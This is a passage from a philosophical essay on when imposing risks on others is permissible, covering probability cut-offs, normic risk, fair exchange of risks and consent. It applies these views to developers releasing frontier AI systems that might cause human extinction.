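A person can be responsible for harm that someone else directly causes. An arms dealer who sells weapons to a murderous dictator is not innocent merely because the dictator gives the orders, and he should refuse the sale even if a competitor will make it. Similarly, the fact that later drivers cause the accidents does not by itself excuse the person whose earlier actions led to them. Staying still may also be a way of doing harm. If an earthquake throws a man onto someone's chest and he stays there until she suffocates, he has not merely allowed her to die. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that, because of cases like this, they are not sure their argument requires immobility, though they expect that whatever it did require would be nearly as bad.

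A better reply is that the drive's distant effects, however many deaths they may cause, are as likely to save any particular person as to kill her, so far as anyone can tell. They therefore worsen nobody's prospects. McCarthy measured burdens by how much worse off a risk makes the person who bears it, and by that measure these effects burden nobody.

MacAskill and Mogensen test this reply with an imaginary ambulance, adapted from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Its computer prevents it from braking for a pedestrian whenever running him over would save a greater number of patients on board. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so buying the ambulance improves everyone's prospects, yet they think it would be wrong to use it. That seems plausible, but the townspeople choose the ambulance knowing in what situation it will kill, while the shopper knows of no such situation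 when choosing to drive. Someone could therefore think it wrong to use the ambulance but permissible to drive to the shops.

MacAskill and Mogensen themselves favour accepting that people should devote their lives to improving the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. Such acts have distant benefits that can be weighed against their distant harms. But this solution permits little else, and few non-consequentialists will welcome it. The reply from individual prospects is easier for a defender of rights to accept, though it faces McKerlie's objection, since it too assesses each person's prospects separately and may overlook the near certainty that someone will die.

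### The exemption problem

Together, the two versions of paralysis show that the right against risk must give way very often, but neither shows that people have no such right. A theory has to explain when someone rightly overrides another person's right not to be exposed to a risk, which Sven Ove Hansson calls the *exemption problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

McCarthy's rule gives only the outline of an answer. The good must "sufficiently" outweigh the burden, and he admits that how much is sufficient may quickly become a matter of intuition. The rule also gives little guidance on who should receive the good. A factory that imposes a given risk could pass the test whether its owner keeps all the profit or the town shares it, but the people living downwind would have very different reasons to accept the risk in each case. Hansson's own proposal depends on whether those people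 benefit from a fair exchange of risks. He doubts that any fixed probability could determine when the right can be overridden.

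## Why a probability cut-off is hard to defend

Song's proposal was a version of the High Risk Thesis, the view that people have a right only against risks above some cut-off probability. For the sake of argument, Smith sets the cut-off at 1 in 500,000. Playing Russian roulette on the sleeper then infringes his right, but making toast doesn't infringe anyone's right, because the chance that it kills the neighbour is one in billions.

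The thesis is the moral counterpart of a risk limit, because its cut-off marks the point at which the person exposed gains a claim. If the thesis is true, a developer whose system had a low enough chance of killing everyone could release it without infringing this right, so the right would not require the developer to get anyone's consent. The release might still be wrong for another reason, such as the number of expected deaths.

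McCarthy doubts that anyone needs a cut-off. His own view already permits most tiny risks, so he thinks a cut-off only adds the problem of where to set it. He admits that this is not a strong objection, since his theory also leaves much to intuition. A cut-off does avoid the conclusion that people infringe their neighbours' rights whenever they do something ordinary that carries a tiny risk. The more serious objections come from particular cases.

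### The stolen penny

A single probability cut-off for every harm would be implausible, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bruise matters much less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick therefore considered a cut-off for expected harm instead. An act would violate someone's rights if the harm's probability multiplied by its size reached the cut-off. The obvious cut-off is the smallest harm that violates a right when it is certain to happen. But in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights.

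Suppose, for illustration, that death is as bad for someone as losing $10 million, which is a billion pennies. A one in a billion chance of death then has the same expected harm as the theft of a penny:

10⁻⁹ × 1,000,000,000 pennies = 1 penny.

The cut-off for death could therefore be no higher than one in a billion, which is about the risk from a toaster, a risk the thesis was meant to allow. The theft of something worth less than a penny would push the cut-off even lower. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson quotes Nozick's remark and agrees that a probability limit is not credible in such a tradition.

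A defender can answer that theft is a poor comparison. A thief wrongs the owner by taking something that was hers to give or keep, so the size of her loss does not measure the wrong. People also cannot live without imposing small risks, whereas they can easily avoid stealing pennies. That is a good reason to have a lower limit for risks and none for thefts, though it does not establish what the limit should be.

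The defender might add that people can agree on a number without having to discover the right one. Speed limits work this way. A car is hardly more dangerous at 31 miles per hour than at 30, and the authorities could have chosen 25. But drivers and police need some figure, and once a legitimate authority has picked a sensible one, it is not arbitrary to hold drivers to it. Nozick allowed for something similar in a footnote. He wrote that any line will look arbitrary to someone who considers only probabilities, but that considerations of another kind might determine where it goes. He knew of no satisfactory theory that did this.

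The United States Supreme Court took a comparable approach in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, usually called the Benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia, and OSHA assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless shown to be. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality of the court, said that a safe workplace need not be risk-free, and that OSHA had to show that workers faced a "significant risk" before lowering the limit. He wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. He left OSHA to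 judge the cases in between.

These replies largely meet the penny argument. Stevens's two examples differ by a factor of a million, and people can tell them apart without knowing where the line between them falls. But neither speed limits nor the Benzene case quite supports the High Risk Thesis. Someone who drives at exactly 30 past a school as the children come out may still wrong them, so the speed limit determines when the police can fine a driver, not where a pedestrian's rights begin. Stevens was interpreting a statute about when an agency may impose costs on employers, and he placed the burden of proof on the agency. For AI, Häggström would place it on the developers, who should show convincingly before deployment that the risk is small. A speed limit also gets its authority from the public body that sets it, and a company that picks its own acceptable probability of catastrophe has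 no such authority.

### The pond and the river

McCarthy raises a different problem with a story about a man who wants to get rid of a toxic chemical and does not want to pay for safe disposal. He can dump it in a pond that he shares with one neighbour, or in a river with a million people living downstream. In Smith's version, the pond exposes the neighbour to a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, while the river exposes each of the million to a chance of 1 in a million. (McCarthy made the neighbour's risk 1 in 100,000, but the argument is the same.)

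With a cut-off of 1 in 500,000, using the pond infringes the neighbour's right, and using the river infringes nobody's. Other things being equal, the man should choose the river. Yet the expected number of victims is 0.001 for the pond and 1 for the river. If the risks to the people downstream are independent, the chance that at least one of them comes to harm is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%,

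which Smith gives as 64%. The High Risk Thesis would thus reward a polluter for spreading the same poison over more people, for instance by building a taller chimney.

McCarthy thinks that if it is wrong to impose the larger risk on one person to save the cost of safe disposal, it is also wrong to impose the smaller risk on a million people for the same saving. He explains that imposing the smaller risk infringes a million rights, which together make a stronger objection than one. This explanation is not available under the High Risk Thesis, because risks below the cut-off then infringe no rights. McCarthy does not claim that the case is decisive, since philosophers have no agreed theory of how rights combine.

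The natural remedy is a second limit, on the risk to the group. Regulators already use such limits. Under HSE's criterion for large accidents, an accident that would kill 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. That rule would not stop the man from using the river, because the chemical would probably harm one or two people at most. A limit on the probability of harming anyone would stop him.

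Such a limit would also forbid many other activities. At HSE's figure of 1 in 1.5 million a year, the use of gas in Great Britain could be expected to kill roughly 40 people annually, so it is almost certain to kill someone. A workable group limit would have to allow for benefits, and probability alone would then no longer determine what is permitted. It is also unclear whose right the limit protects. Each person downstream faces a risk below the individual cut-off, so none of them has a complaint under the High Risk Thesis. A group limit therefore answers the pond and river argument as regulation, but only by adding something to the individual right. It would do little about an AI catastrophe that killed everyone together, because the chance that anyone dies would then equal each person's own chance of dying.

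### Many small risks

Risks can accumulate over time as well as across people. As Häggström warned, a 2% limit applied to each AI model separately would make extinction more likely than survival after a few dozen releases (35 if the risks are independent).

The total risk depends on whether the releases are independent. If one unknown fact, such as whether a shared training method is safe, determined the outcome of every release, the total risk would stay at 2% however many releases there were. Real releases probably fall somewhere between these two cases. A lower limit postpones the problem. At one in a million per release, the chance of extinction would reach 50% after about 693,000 independent releases.

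But it is not obvious what counts as one release. A developer with a 1% limit and a system that carries a 2% risk could divide the launch into ten updates, each carrying a 0.2% risk. Every update would pass, but together they would impose almost all of the original risk. The High Risk Thesis has the same weakness, because it applies the cut-off to each act separately.

Nozick saw a version of this problem in which many people each do something slightly dangerous. Each act has too small a chance of harming a given person to frighten him, but together the acts may present a significant danger. Banning them all would be needlessly strict, since some could go ahead without harm. Somebody then has to decide which to allow, perhaps by taxing each act or by permitting only the most valuable. Nozick found this awkward because he was describing people without a government, among whom nobody is entitled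 to make that decision.

A defender's best reply is to cap the total risk. If the whole industry were allowed to impose at most a 2% risk and expected to make 35 releases, each could carry a risk of about 0.058%, or roughly 1 in 1,700. A developer would gain nothing by dividing a launch into smaller updates, since they would all count towards the same total. The cap has to cover the whole industry, because five companies with separate 2% allowances could together impose a risk of almost 10%.

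A cap of this kind answers the argument from repetition, but it changes the right considerably, because whether a release infringes anyone's right now depends on what other companies have already done. If the first developer uses most of the allowance, a later and safer system may exceed the cap, and it would be strange to say that only the later developer had done anything objectionable. Dividing up the allowance also requires judgments that a probability does not provide about which projects are worth the risk and who should be allowed to run them.

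### Russian roulette at long odds

None of these remedies helps with a case in which one person takes a single, very small risk with another's life for no good reason. Imagine 100,000 six-shooters, only one of which is loaded, with a bullet in one of its chambers. A man picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The chance that he kills her is

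1/100,000 × 1/6 = 1/600,000.

This risk is below Smith's cut-off of 1 in 500,000, so on the High Risk Thesis the man has infringed no right. With enough revolvers, the risk would be smaller than that of making toast. It would also fall below any limit a legislature or court was likely to choose, endanger only one person and use up very little of any cap.

The shot still looks like an infringement. Smith finds the same signs of one as in the original game and is even inclined to allow extreme force and severe punishment. That seems too strong, since killing the man to remove a 1 in 600,000 chance of death looks disproportionate. But a bystander would certainly be allowed to knock the gun out of his hand, though not to knock a slice of bread out of a neighbour's.

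Nozick suggested that society forbids such games because they are not valuable enough, while it allows mines and railways, which may be just as dangerous to passers-by. He also observed that the games are not a normal part of people's lives. Smith doubts that either point explains the difference. Making toast would be no worse if hardly anyone owned a toaster. In Shirley Jackson's story *The Lottery*, villagers regularly draw lots to choose someone to stone to death, and the custom is not made any better by being traditional and important to them.

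McCarthy, following Thomson, appeals to intention instead. He compares a Sunday drive that imposes a one in a million risk of death on someone with a game of Russian roulette that imposes the same risk, using a gun with a million chambers. The driver and the player get equal pleasure. But the driver merely foresees the risk, whereas imposing it is the point of the game, and intending something bad may make an act harder to justify. McCarthy adds that a believer in the High Risk Thesis cannot easily use this explanation. If a bad intention matters because it makes an infringement worse, it can't matter below the cut-off, where, according to the thesis, there is no infringement.

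Smith replies with the example of a man whose toaster is broken. Someone offers to make him toast if he will play the game with 100,000 revolvers on his neighbour. Like a man with a working toaster, he only wants toast and has no wish to endanger his neighbour. If he accepts, he acts hardly any better than someone who plays for the thrill, and others may still stop him by force.

McCarthy could say that this man does intend the risk, as a means of getting the toast. Smith answers that if the risk counts as intended here, it must also count as intended when someone makes toast in the usual way. That is doubtful, because the person offering the toast may be offering it in exchange for the danger to the neighbour, whereas the danger of a fire plays no part in toasting the bread.

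Smith's reverse case is more convincing. A man who doesn't want toast switches on his toaster solely to expose his neighbour to the tiny chance of a fatal fire. He intends the risk, and his neighbour would have reason to find him sinister. But if she broke his fingers or smashed the toaster to stop him, most people would then sympathise with him. Intention may make some difference, but it does not explain why one of these risks warrants force and the other does not.

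### Risk as what would normally happen

Smith's own explanation uses *normic* risk, the measure mentioned earlier, on which a harm is a greater risk the less special explanation it would need. He ranks the ways the world might be by how normal they are, with the most normal at rank zero. He then compares the rank of the most normal situations in which someone performs the act with the rank of the most normal ones in which the act causes harm. The difference is the abnormality of the harm. If the harm occurs in some of the most normal situations in which someone performs the act, its abnormality is zero and the risk is as high as it can be.

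When the man fires one of his 100,000 revolvers, the bullet has to be in some chamber, and the one under the hammer is as normal a place for it as any other. His neighbour's death would be very improbable but would need no special explanation, just as no lottery result needs more explanation than another. The normic risk is therefore at its maximum, however many revolvers there are. The normic risk of a fatal toaster fire is low, because such a fire would need a special explanation.

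Smith therefore proposes that people have a right against high normic risk. This right distinguishes the roulette case from the toast case, which neither the High Risk Thesis in its usual form nor McCarthy's right against all risk can do. Smith's proposal is close to the kind of theory Nozick hoped for, since it can forbid one act and allow another that is more likely to do harm.

The proposal also handles the pond and the river, at least as most people would imagine them. Each person downstream might swallow more or less of the chemical, and some of the possible amounts are harmful, so if any one of them fell ill, no special explanation would be needed. All million are therefore at maximum normic risk, and using the river infringes a million rights, while using the pond infringes one. More generally, if harm to somebody in a group would be normal, then harm to some particular member would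 be normal, so a high normic risk to the group can't be made up of low normic risks to everyone in it.

Smith's view becomes harder to accept when he adds a high fence along the river and penalties for trespassing. Anyone who reached the water would now have done something unusual, so the normic risk to each person is low and using the river may infringe no rights. Smith accepts this even if so many people live downstream that the chance of somebody being harmed is still about 64%. He suggests that the polluter would not be fully responsible, because the victim climbed the fence. Many people will think that a polluter who expects a victim should not be excused so easily. Smith replies that anyone who thinks the river is always worse should stop trying to derive that result from individual rights alone.

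Normic risk also does not accumulate. If a disaster would be highly abnormal after any one of 35 releases, it would be about equally abnormal after all of them, unless the systems affect one another. Smith's measure avoids the argument from repetition by leaving out the growth in probability that made repetition worrying. He notes that one could accept both a right against high probabilities and a right against high normic risk. This would cover a fenced river that was still very likely to hurt a particular person. But we would again have to choose a probability, and a series of acts could still fall below both cut-offs.

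On this measure, how a developer makes an AI safe matters more than the final probability of catastrophe. Häggström argues that a highly capable AI may develop goals very different from human ones unless its makers ensure otherwise, and that no finite set of tests can cover every situation it will meet. If developers cannot tell which goals their training will produce, a dangerous goal is like the bullet in the revolvers. It may be improbable, but nothing about the training rules it out, and a catastrophe would need no further explanation. On Smith's view, releasing the AI would then infringe everyone's rights, even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion.

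A developer could change this verdict by adding the equivalent of fences, such as independent safeguards that would all have to fail before anyone was harmed. But Smith's excuse for the polluter would be weaker here, because a developer is usually responsible for its own safeguards, whereas the owner in his toaster example neither knew about nor controlled the faulty wiring.

### Following rules instead of estimating risks

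All the arguments so far assume that each act has a definite probability of causing harm. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, argues that many acts have none. In her example, the owner of Faustus, a good-natured Pit Bull, wants to know how likely an hour's walk is to end in a serious accident. If a country has 365 such accidents in 365 million hours of dog-walking a year, the average is one in a million per hour. But Faustus's breed has a bad reputation and he lives in a crowded area, which may raise the risk, while his owner is experienced and nearly always keeps him on a leash, which may lower it. The available studies do not measure most of these effects.

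The owner could keep looking for better evidence, but that would be an enormous amount of work for a walk. She could instead make rough adjustments to the average. In Burri's illustration, she multiplies it by ten for the breed and two for the crowds, then divides it by five for her experience, two for the dog's temperament and two for the leash. The result is the original average, and she has no reason to trust any of the steps. Or she could use the average unadjusted, knowing that it describes other people's dogs as much as her own.

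Burri thinks that even an ideally careful reasoner with the same evidence would often refuse to put a number on the risk. If the walk is permissible only when its risk is below a cut-off, there would be no answer in those cases to whether it is permissible, which is hard to believe about walking a dog. Burri allows for exceptions. If everything about an owner makes her safer than average, the owner can be confident that her risk is below average without knowing what it is.

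Burri proposes that people should generally follow their society's rules of due care, such as leash laws, instead of relying on individual estimates. These rules are defensible only if they keep the total risk to society sufficiently low when people generally obey them, and no alternative is as safe but less restrictive. A person can depart from a rule when its purpose does not apply. For example, a retired police dog handler may skip a compulsory training course for new owners. But a beginner should not adopt an aggressive dog that could easily overpower him, even if he always keeps it on a leash as the law requires.

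This defends conventional limits better than the comparison with speed limits did, because the rules have a purpose that people can use to interpret them. But part of the original problem remains, because someone still has to decide how much total risk is "sufficiently low" for the rules to allow, and Burri's account does not include a figure.

She offers it only for activities that law and custom already regulate defensibly, and her rules depend on data about how much harm the activity causes across society. Such data exist for dog-walking but not for AI catastrophe. A developer could not claim to have taken due care just by following its industry's usual practice, because nobody has the record needed to show that the practice keeps the risk low. The developer's own estimate would be no more secure, because if a careful reasoner cannot put a number on the risk of an hour's walk with Faustus,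 it will be much harder for a developer to show that its system's risk is below one in a billion.

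## Risk as part of a fair exchange

Sven Ove Hansson's solution to the exemption problem takes into account who gains from a risk, which a probability cut-off does not. He holds that others may override a person's right against risk if that person gets enough in return. His *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* works out what "enough" means by trying five rules in turn, each correcting a fault in the one before.

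### From total benefit to a fair share

The simplest rule allows a risk whenever the benefit outweighs it. Hansson rejects this rule because the benefit may go to people other than those who bear the risk. He imagines a polluting industry in Sweden that brings the whole population economic gains greater than the total harm to health. The people living nearby bear all of the health risk and receive only a small part of the money. The industry would nevertheless be acceptable under standard risk analysis.

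An obvious correction is to require that the benefit go to the person exposed. But a resident of Stockholm gains nothing from most of the car journeys that endanger her, so this rule would let her stop almost all traffic. She does gain from a general permission to drive. If she lets others drive and they let her drive, each accepts a small risk in return for a freedom that is worth more. Hansson's third rule therefore allows a risk that several people share if the whole arrangement leaves the person exposed better off. (The legal scholar George Fletcher based a theory of accident law on a similar idea of reciprocal risk.)

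This covers only exchanges of the same risk. Hansson describes a woman who lives near a factory whose product she never uses. She uses a product from a distant factory, and someone who lives near that factory uses the product made near her. Each of them bears a small risk for the other's benefit, though the chemicals and products are different. The fourth rule allows such exchanges, which may involve long chains of people. Its test is whether the whole social system of risk-taking works to the advantage of the person exposed.

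The fourth rule is still too weak. In another of Hansson's examples, an upper class leads a protected life while a lower class does all the dangerous work. The workers are only slightly better off than they would be outside society, but that is enough to satisfy the fourth rule. His final rule adds that the system must be equitable. People may expose someone to a risk only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a system might also have to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability.

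Under Hansson's final rule, someone who imposes a risk on a particular person, say Ms Smith, must show sufficient reason for exposing her to it. Standard risk analysis requires them to show only that the risk is worth taking overall.

A fair share of the benefits may not be enough. A factory owner could pay the neighbours generously while refusing to let them question how the plant is run. Hansson (2013), in *The Ethics of Risk*, therefore also demands equal influence. Each person should have as much influence over the risk as everyone similarly exposed could have without losing the benefits that justify it. This is less than a veto, because if every resident of a town could forbid others to drive or to heat their houses with coal, they would block one another and nobody would get the benefits.

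### A right to impose some risks

Hansson's account treats every imposed risk as something that needs an excuse. The German philosopher Klaus Steigleder thinks this overlooks the rights of the person who acts. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) proposes two principles: every person has a right that others not expose them to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reason, and every person has a right, within limits, to act in ways that impose risks on others. In cases of doubt, the right against risk takes priority because the person who acts can choose whether to go ahead, while the people affected depend on that choice.

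The two principles lead him to distinguish two types of risk. *Risks to freedom*, or F-risks, are those people may generally impose, because a ban would overly restrict the person acting. *Risks to well-being*, or W-risks, are those people may impose only with a special justification.

Many F-risks are minor. In Steigleder's example, Miller drinks coffee while reading a borrowed book. She probably won't spill any, and if she does, she can buy the owner another copy. She should put the coffee away if the book is a signed first edition or if she could not afford to replace it. F-risks also include some risks of death to single individuals, provided the person acting can control the danger and takes the necessary care. Steigleder gives careful driving as an example.

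Steigleder prefers this explanation of driving to Hansson's because some pedestrians and cyclists never drive, so they cannot be exchanging one driving risk for another. Hansson could answer that they endanger people in other ways and eat food that lorries deliver, but Steigleder thinks it is hard to tell whether all these risks balance.

He is right about the difficulty, but control does not fully explain why driving is permissible either. A careful driver can still kill someone if a tyre that looked sound bursts or the driver has an unexpected heart attack. Steigleder treats the health risk from exhaust fumes as a W-risk, because no single driver controls the combined effect of everyone's emissions. His account explains well why a careful driver need not ask each pedestrian for permission. To explain why a society may permit traffic that will predictably kill some people, we also have to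 point to what those people get from it.

Steigleder allows for this in his treatment of W-risks, where he recognises three sufficient reasons for imposing such a risk: the agreement of the people affected, a more important right that takes priority in an emergency, and what he calls *normative inevitability*. A risk is inevitable in this sense if it belongs to a social practice that prevents greater risks or protects people's rights better than the available alternatives. Refrigeration, heating and modern farming are dangerous in some ways, but they protect people from spoiled food, cold and hunger.

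Like Hansson, he requires that such a practice benefit each person exposed. Some people may bear more risk than others if a more equal arrangement would leave everyone worse protected, but those people or their descendants must generally have a chance to leave the disadvantaged group. Society must also act as an insurer for those who are harmed, and the people who gain most from the practice must pay the most towards that insurance.

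### What kind of gain is enough

Hansson's word "advantage" does not limit the kind of benefit that can make up for a risk, and neither does the exchange between two factories. If each resident of a town saved enough money on household goods, the savings might seem to make up for a substantial chance of being paralysed. One objection to fair exchange is that such different benefits and risks cannot be measured on a common scale.

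The legal scholar Gregory Keating offers a partial answer in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, where he argues that avoiding serious physical harm takes priority over providing ordinary benefits. Losing one's sight or the use of one's legs makes almost any plan harder to carry out, while few benefits help as broadly. Keating observes that exceptional hand-eye coordination is essential to a top tennis player but largely wasted on a law professor. A collection of conveniences therefore does not replace what a person loses through a grave injury.

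Keating concludes that only some gains are important enough to justify a "significant risk" of devastating injury. He judges this by "comparable value" instead of cost and benefit. Preventing other grave injuries would presumably qualify, while slightly cheaper goods would not.

American law already contains rules of this kind. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company should stop spending on safety when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar's worth of harm. But the law on pesticides in food requires a reasonable certainty that no harm will result, regardless of cost. The Clean Air Act requires factories to cut some hazardous pollutants as far as is achievable. Keating interprets this kind of requirement to mean that an industry must keep reducing a significant risk until it is no longer significant or further cuts would endanger the industry.

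This makes comparison easier, because nobody has to work out how much of each consumer good would offset a spinal injury. Steigleder's test has a similar advantage, since it mostly compares risks with other risks. But Keating's view also has problems. He needs to say when a risk is significant, which brings back some of the vagueness of a probability cut-off. He also needs to say which activity's value counts. A drive to buy ice cream has little value, but the freedom to travel by car gets people to work and to hospital. If one judges driving as a whole, the important journeys justify the trivial ones. That seems acceptable for cars, because licensing each journey would be very intrusive, but an industry could use the same reasoning to justify any frivolous product by grouping it with a useful one.

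### The factory and the question of a baseline

Hansson's rule can permit a factory whose neighbours gain nothing from it, because they may use goods from other factories that endanger other people. The exposure becomes unfair if they get nothing in return. If a city puts all its dirty industry in one poor district and sells the products elsewhere, the residents bear risks for everybody but benefit little from risks that others bear. For Keating, even cheap goods in return would not be enough if the factory imposed a significant risk of cancer.

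The owner might reply that the district would have no jobs without the factory, so the residents are better off on balance. Whether they are depends on the baseline, the situation used for comparison. A society with no industry is such a low baseline that almost any factory would count as an improvement.

Suppose that jobs and services from the factory are worth 10 units to each resident and that the health risk is a burden of 4. Compared with having no factory, each resident gains 6. Now suppose that a filter would reduce the burden to 1, and that its cost would reduce the jobs and services to 9. With the filter, each resident would gain

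9 − 1 = 8.

The unfiltered factory is therefore an advantage of 6 by one baseline and a loss of 2 by the other.

Steigleder discusses a worker who can support his family only by taking a job with dangerous chemicals. Accepting the job may be rational, but Steigleder thinks this does not entitle the employer to expose the worker if she could easily make the work safer. A surgeon who offers a desperate patient a risky operation is different, because she has no control over the illness that makes the operation necessary. The same reasoning supports using the filtered factory as the baseline, since the owner decides whether to install the filter. More generally, a company should compare its activity with safer ways it could provide the same benefits, and not only with providing nothing.

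This baseline is still debatable when safety measures reduce the benefit. A filter that eliminated half the jobs would protect the residents' lungs but lower their incomes, and some of them would rather keep the jobs and breathe the fumes. That is one reason for the demand that residents have influence over the decision.

### Who gains from frontier AI

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) begins by sorting the people concerned into those exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who make the decision. It then looks for ethically problematic combinations of these roles. One person can have all three. Most motorists, for example, benefit from driving, face its dangers and vote for the governments that regulate it. With frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, the roles are much more often held by different people.

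A few companies create the risk by deciding what to train and release. Investors and paying customers support them, but an individual subscriber, like a single driver adding to air pollution, contributes too little to make a difference alone. If a system caused a global catastrophe, the people exposed would include subscribers, people who had refused to use AI and people who had never heard of the company.

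People who do not use AI may still benefit from it, as a patient does if researchers use it to find a better drug. But that benefit does not count in favour of the next release if existing or more specialised systems could find the drug. The better baseline is then a world that uses those systems and avoids the extra danger. Keating's test would also distinguish between uses, since treating a fatal disease may be of comparable value to avoiding grave harm, while writing office emails faster is not. A developer that sells both uses in one product could rely on the medical benefit only if the medical work needed a system that dangerous.

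The benefits also reach some countries much sooner than others, because using AI depends on income, internet access and how well a system works in the local language. The profits go mainly to shareholders and to the places where the companies pay wages and taxes. Adoption rates are only a rough guide to who benefits, since they include people who use a chatbot for amusement and leave out patients treated with a drug that AI helped develop. But suppose that 40% of adults use AI in one country and 10% in another. Both countries would face the same risk of human extinction, so the second would need to gain in some other way for the exchange to be equally good for its people.

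Developers can answer that the largest benefits are still to come and that poorer countries may gain most from cheap medical advice or teaching. The exchange could then benefit everyone in expectation. This argument would be stronger if some institution were committed to delivering those benefits. Without one, a farmer in a country with little access to AI bears the risk now and depends on the goodwill of companies or foreign governments for her share of the benefits.

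She also cannot impose anything similar in return. The executives estimate the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25%, and nothing she does in ordinary life exposes a developer to a danger of that size. But if a developer met Stuart Russell's proposed limit of one in 100 million a year, the risk would be less than a sixtieth of the one British people faced from gas in the late 1990s. People commonly exchange risks that small, so the developer could much more plausibly claim to be taking part in such an exchange. It would still have to show that the people exposed received a fair share.

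They have little influence, even where they benefit well. The twelve developers' safety policies examined in 2025 scored close to zero for seeking public input. A customer who cancels a subscription loses the benefit but is still exposed to the risk. Citizens of the countries where the companies are based can press for regulation, but most people in the world have no vote there. This is far from Hansson's standard, under which everyone similarly exposed would have similar influence.

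### A system that fails only once

Sharing the benefits of AI development more widely and giving outsiders a say might make the exchange fairer, but an exchange that is fair on average can still end in ruin. People tolerate the risks of traffic partly because its benefits continue while society compensates victims, learns from accidents and makes roads safer. If AI caused human extinction, there would be nobody to compensate and no later benefits to share.

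*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* raises a related problem about averages. Hansson compares a 0.001 probability of an accident that kills 50 people with a 0.1 probability of one that kills a single person. The expected deaths are

0.001 × 50 = 0.05 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

Someone who made thousands of such choices could expect to save lives by always picking the lower figure, because good and bad luck would roughly even out. In a single choice, picking the lower figure might still lead to 50 deaths. Hansson thinks some disasters, such as a nuclear war, are too large to even out this way, even if every human decision aimed at the best average result.

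A defender could reply that fairness concerns people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. If everyone has good prospects and runs the same risk, nobody has been singled out, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would spread the harm more equally than road deaths do. But Hansson also requires the system to work to each person's advantage, and it is uncertain whether someone should accept a small chance of losing everything in exchange for a larger income.

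Keating argues that when a risk could kill or permanently disable people, its terms have to be justifiable to them before anyone imposes it, because no later payment can make good the harm. By contrast, Keating thinks later payment was both efficient and fair in a well-known American case of 1910, because money could make good the damage. A shipowner had kept his ship tied to another man's dock during a violent storm. The ship survived, the dock was damaged and the court made the shipowner pay.

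Steigleder's requirement of communal insurance has a similar limit. A society can support the families of people killed in factories or on roads, but it cannot insure itself against its own destruction. He classes risks that could harm a great many people as W-risks even when they appear controllable, so careful management alone would not make a dangerous AI system permissible. For catastrophic risks, he advises erring on the side of too much precaution, unless the precautions themselves could cause a catastrophe.

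## The consent of each person exposed

Hansson's rule can justify a risk to people who never agreed to it, provided they get a fair share in return. If they do agree, their consent can justify the risk even when they get little in return. If all three passengers in Häggström's taxi had told the driver to jump the bridge, he would not have wronged them by jumping, however little the five minutes were worth. A taxi driver can easily ask his passengers, but a developer whose system might kill everyone would have to ask everyone in the world.

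### What counts as consent

Medicine has the most developed rules on consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient validly consents to a treatment if she is capable of deciding, her doctors have told her the relevant facts, she understands them and she agrees voluntarily. She may also refuse, even if every expert thinks she is making a mistake. A Jehovah's Witness can turn down a blood transfusion that would save his life. A volunteer in medical research can withdraw at any point.

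A refusal can be binding even when the person understands too little to give valid consent. Suppose a patient refuses a safe and useful operation because he has misunderstood the facts, and there is no time to correct him. The same misunderstanding would have made his consent defective, but doctors still may not restrain him and operate.

A patient gives *express* consent by signing a form or saying yes. She gives *tacit* consent by staying silent where everyone understands silence as agreement, such as when a nurse approaches with a syringe. In both cases she has actually consented. *Hypothetical* consent is a claim about what someone would agree to under certain conditions. Doctors often appeal to it when they treat an unconscious patient in an emergency, on the grounds that she would have agreed if awake.

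### The veto dilemma

Häggström at first finds it plausible that Altman would act immorally by risking Häggström's life without his informed consent. He drops this formulation because of a dilemma he draws from Hansson's work on consent outside medicine. If everyone affected by a project may refuse, a single refusal stops it, and the technological progress that has made societies rich would end. If the project may go ahead despite refusals, some people will bear its risks without agreeing to them. Hansson thinks it is wrong to call the second procedure informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

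A single refusal prevents unanimous consent, so unanimity is unlikely in a large enough population even if almost everyone is willing. Suppose each person has a one in a million chance of refusing, independently of the others. By the same arithmetic as for the polluted river, the chance that nobody refuses in a city of a million people is about 37%. Among eight billion people, the expected number of refusals is about 8,000.

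Hansson has two other reasons for keeping informed consent out of large projects. The first is that nobody can say precisely who belongs to the affected group. The second is that the procedure asks people to accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should have helped work out the alternatives. The first problem doesn't arise for a risk of human extinction, which affects everyone, but the second gets worse, because a company that asks the public about a finished model has already decided what kind of system to build. Hansson does think informed consent can work between a company and individual customers or employees, whom it can ask one at a time.

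The philosopher Jukka Varelius tries to escape the dilemma by making each person's power over a decision depend on what they have at stake. Only some people would keep a veto. For example, an owner could not forbid others to use land that meant nothing to him if they needed it to survive. This works well for a local project, where a few people may lose their homes and the rest may lose a pleasant view. It helps much less with an AI catastrophe, because everyone's life is at stake. Either everybody gets a veto, which brings the dilemma back, or everybody gets an equal and much smaller share of the decision, which is closer to a vote.

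The dilemma does show that a project can be permissible without everyone's consent. But a right against risk can be overridden, so its defender can give weight to each refusal without treating it as a veto. The person who refused is still owed a justification that does not rely on his consent.

### What a developer could disclose

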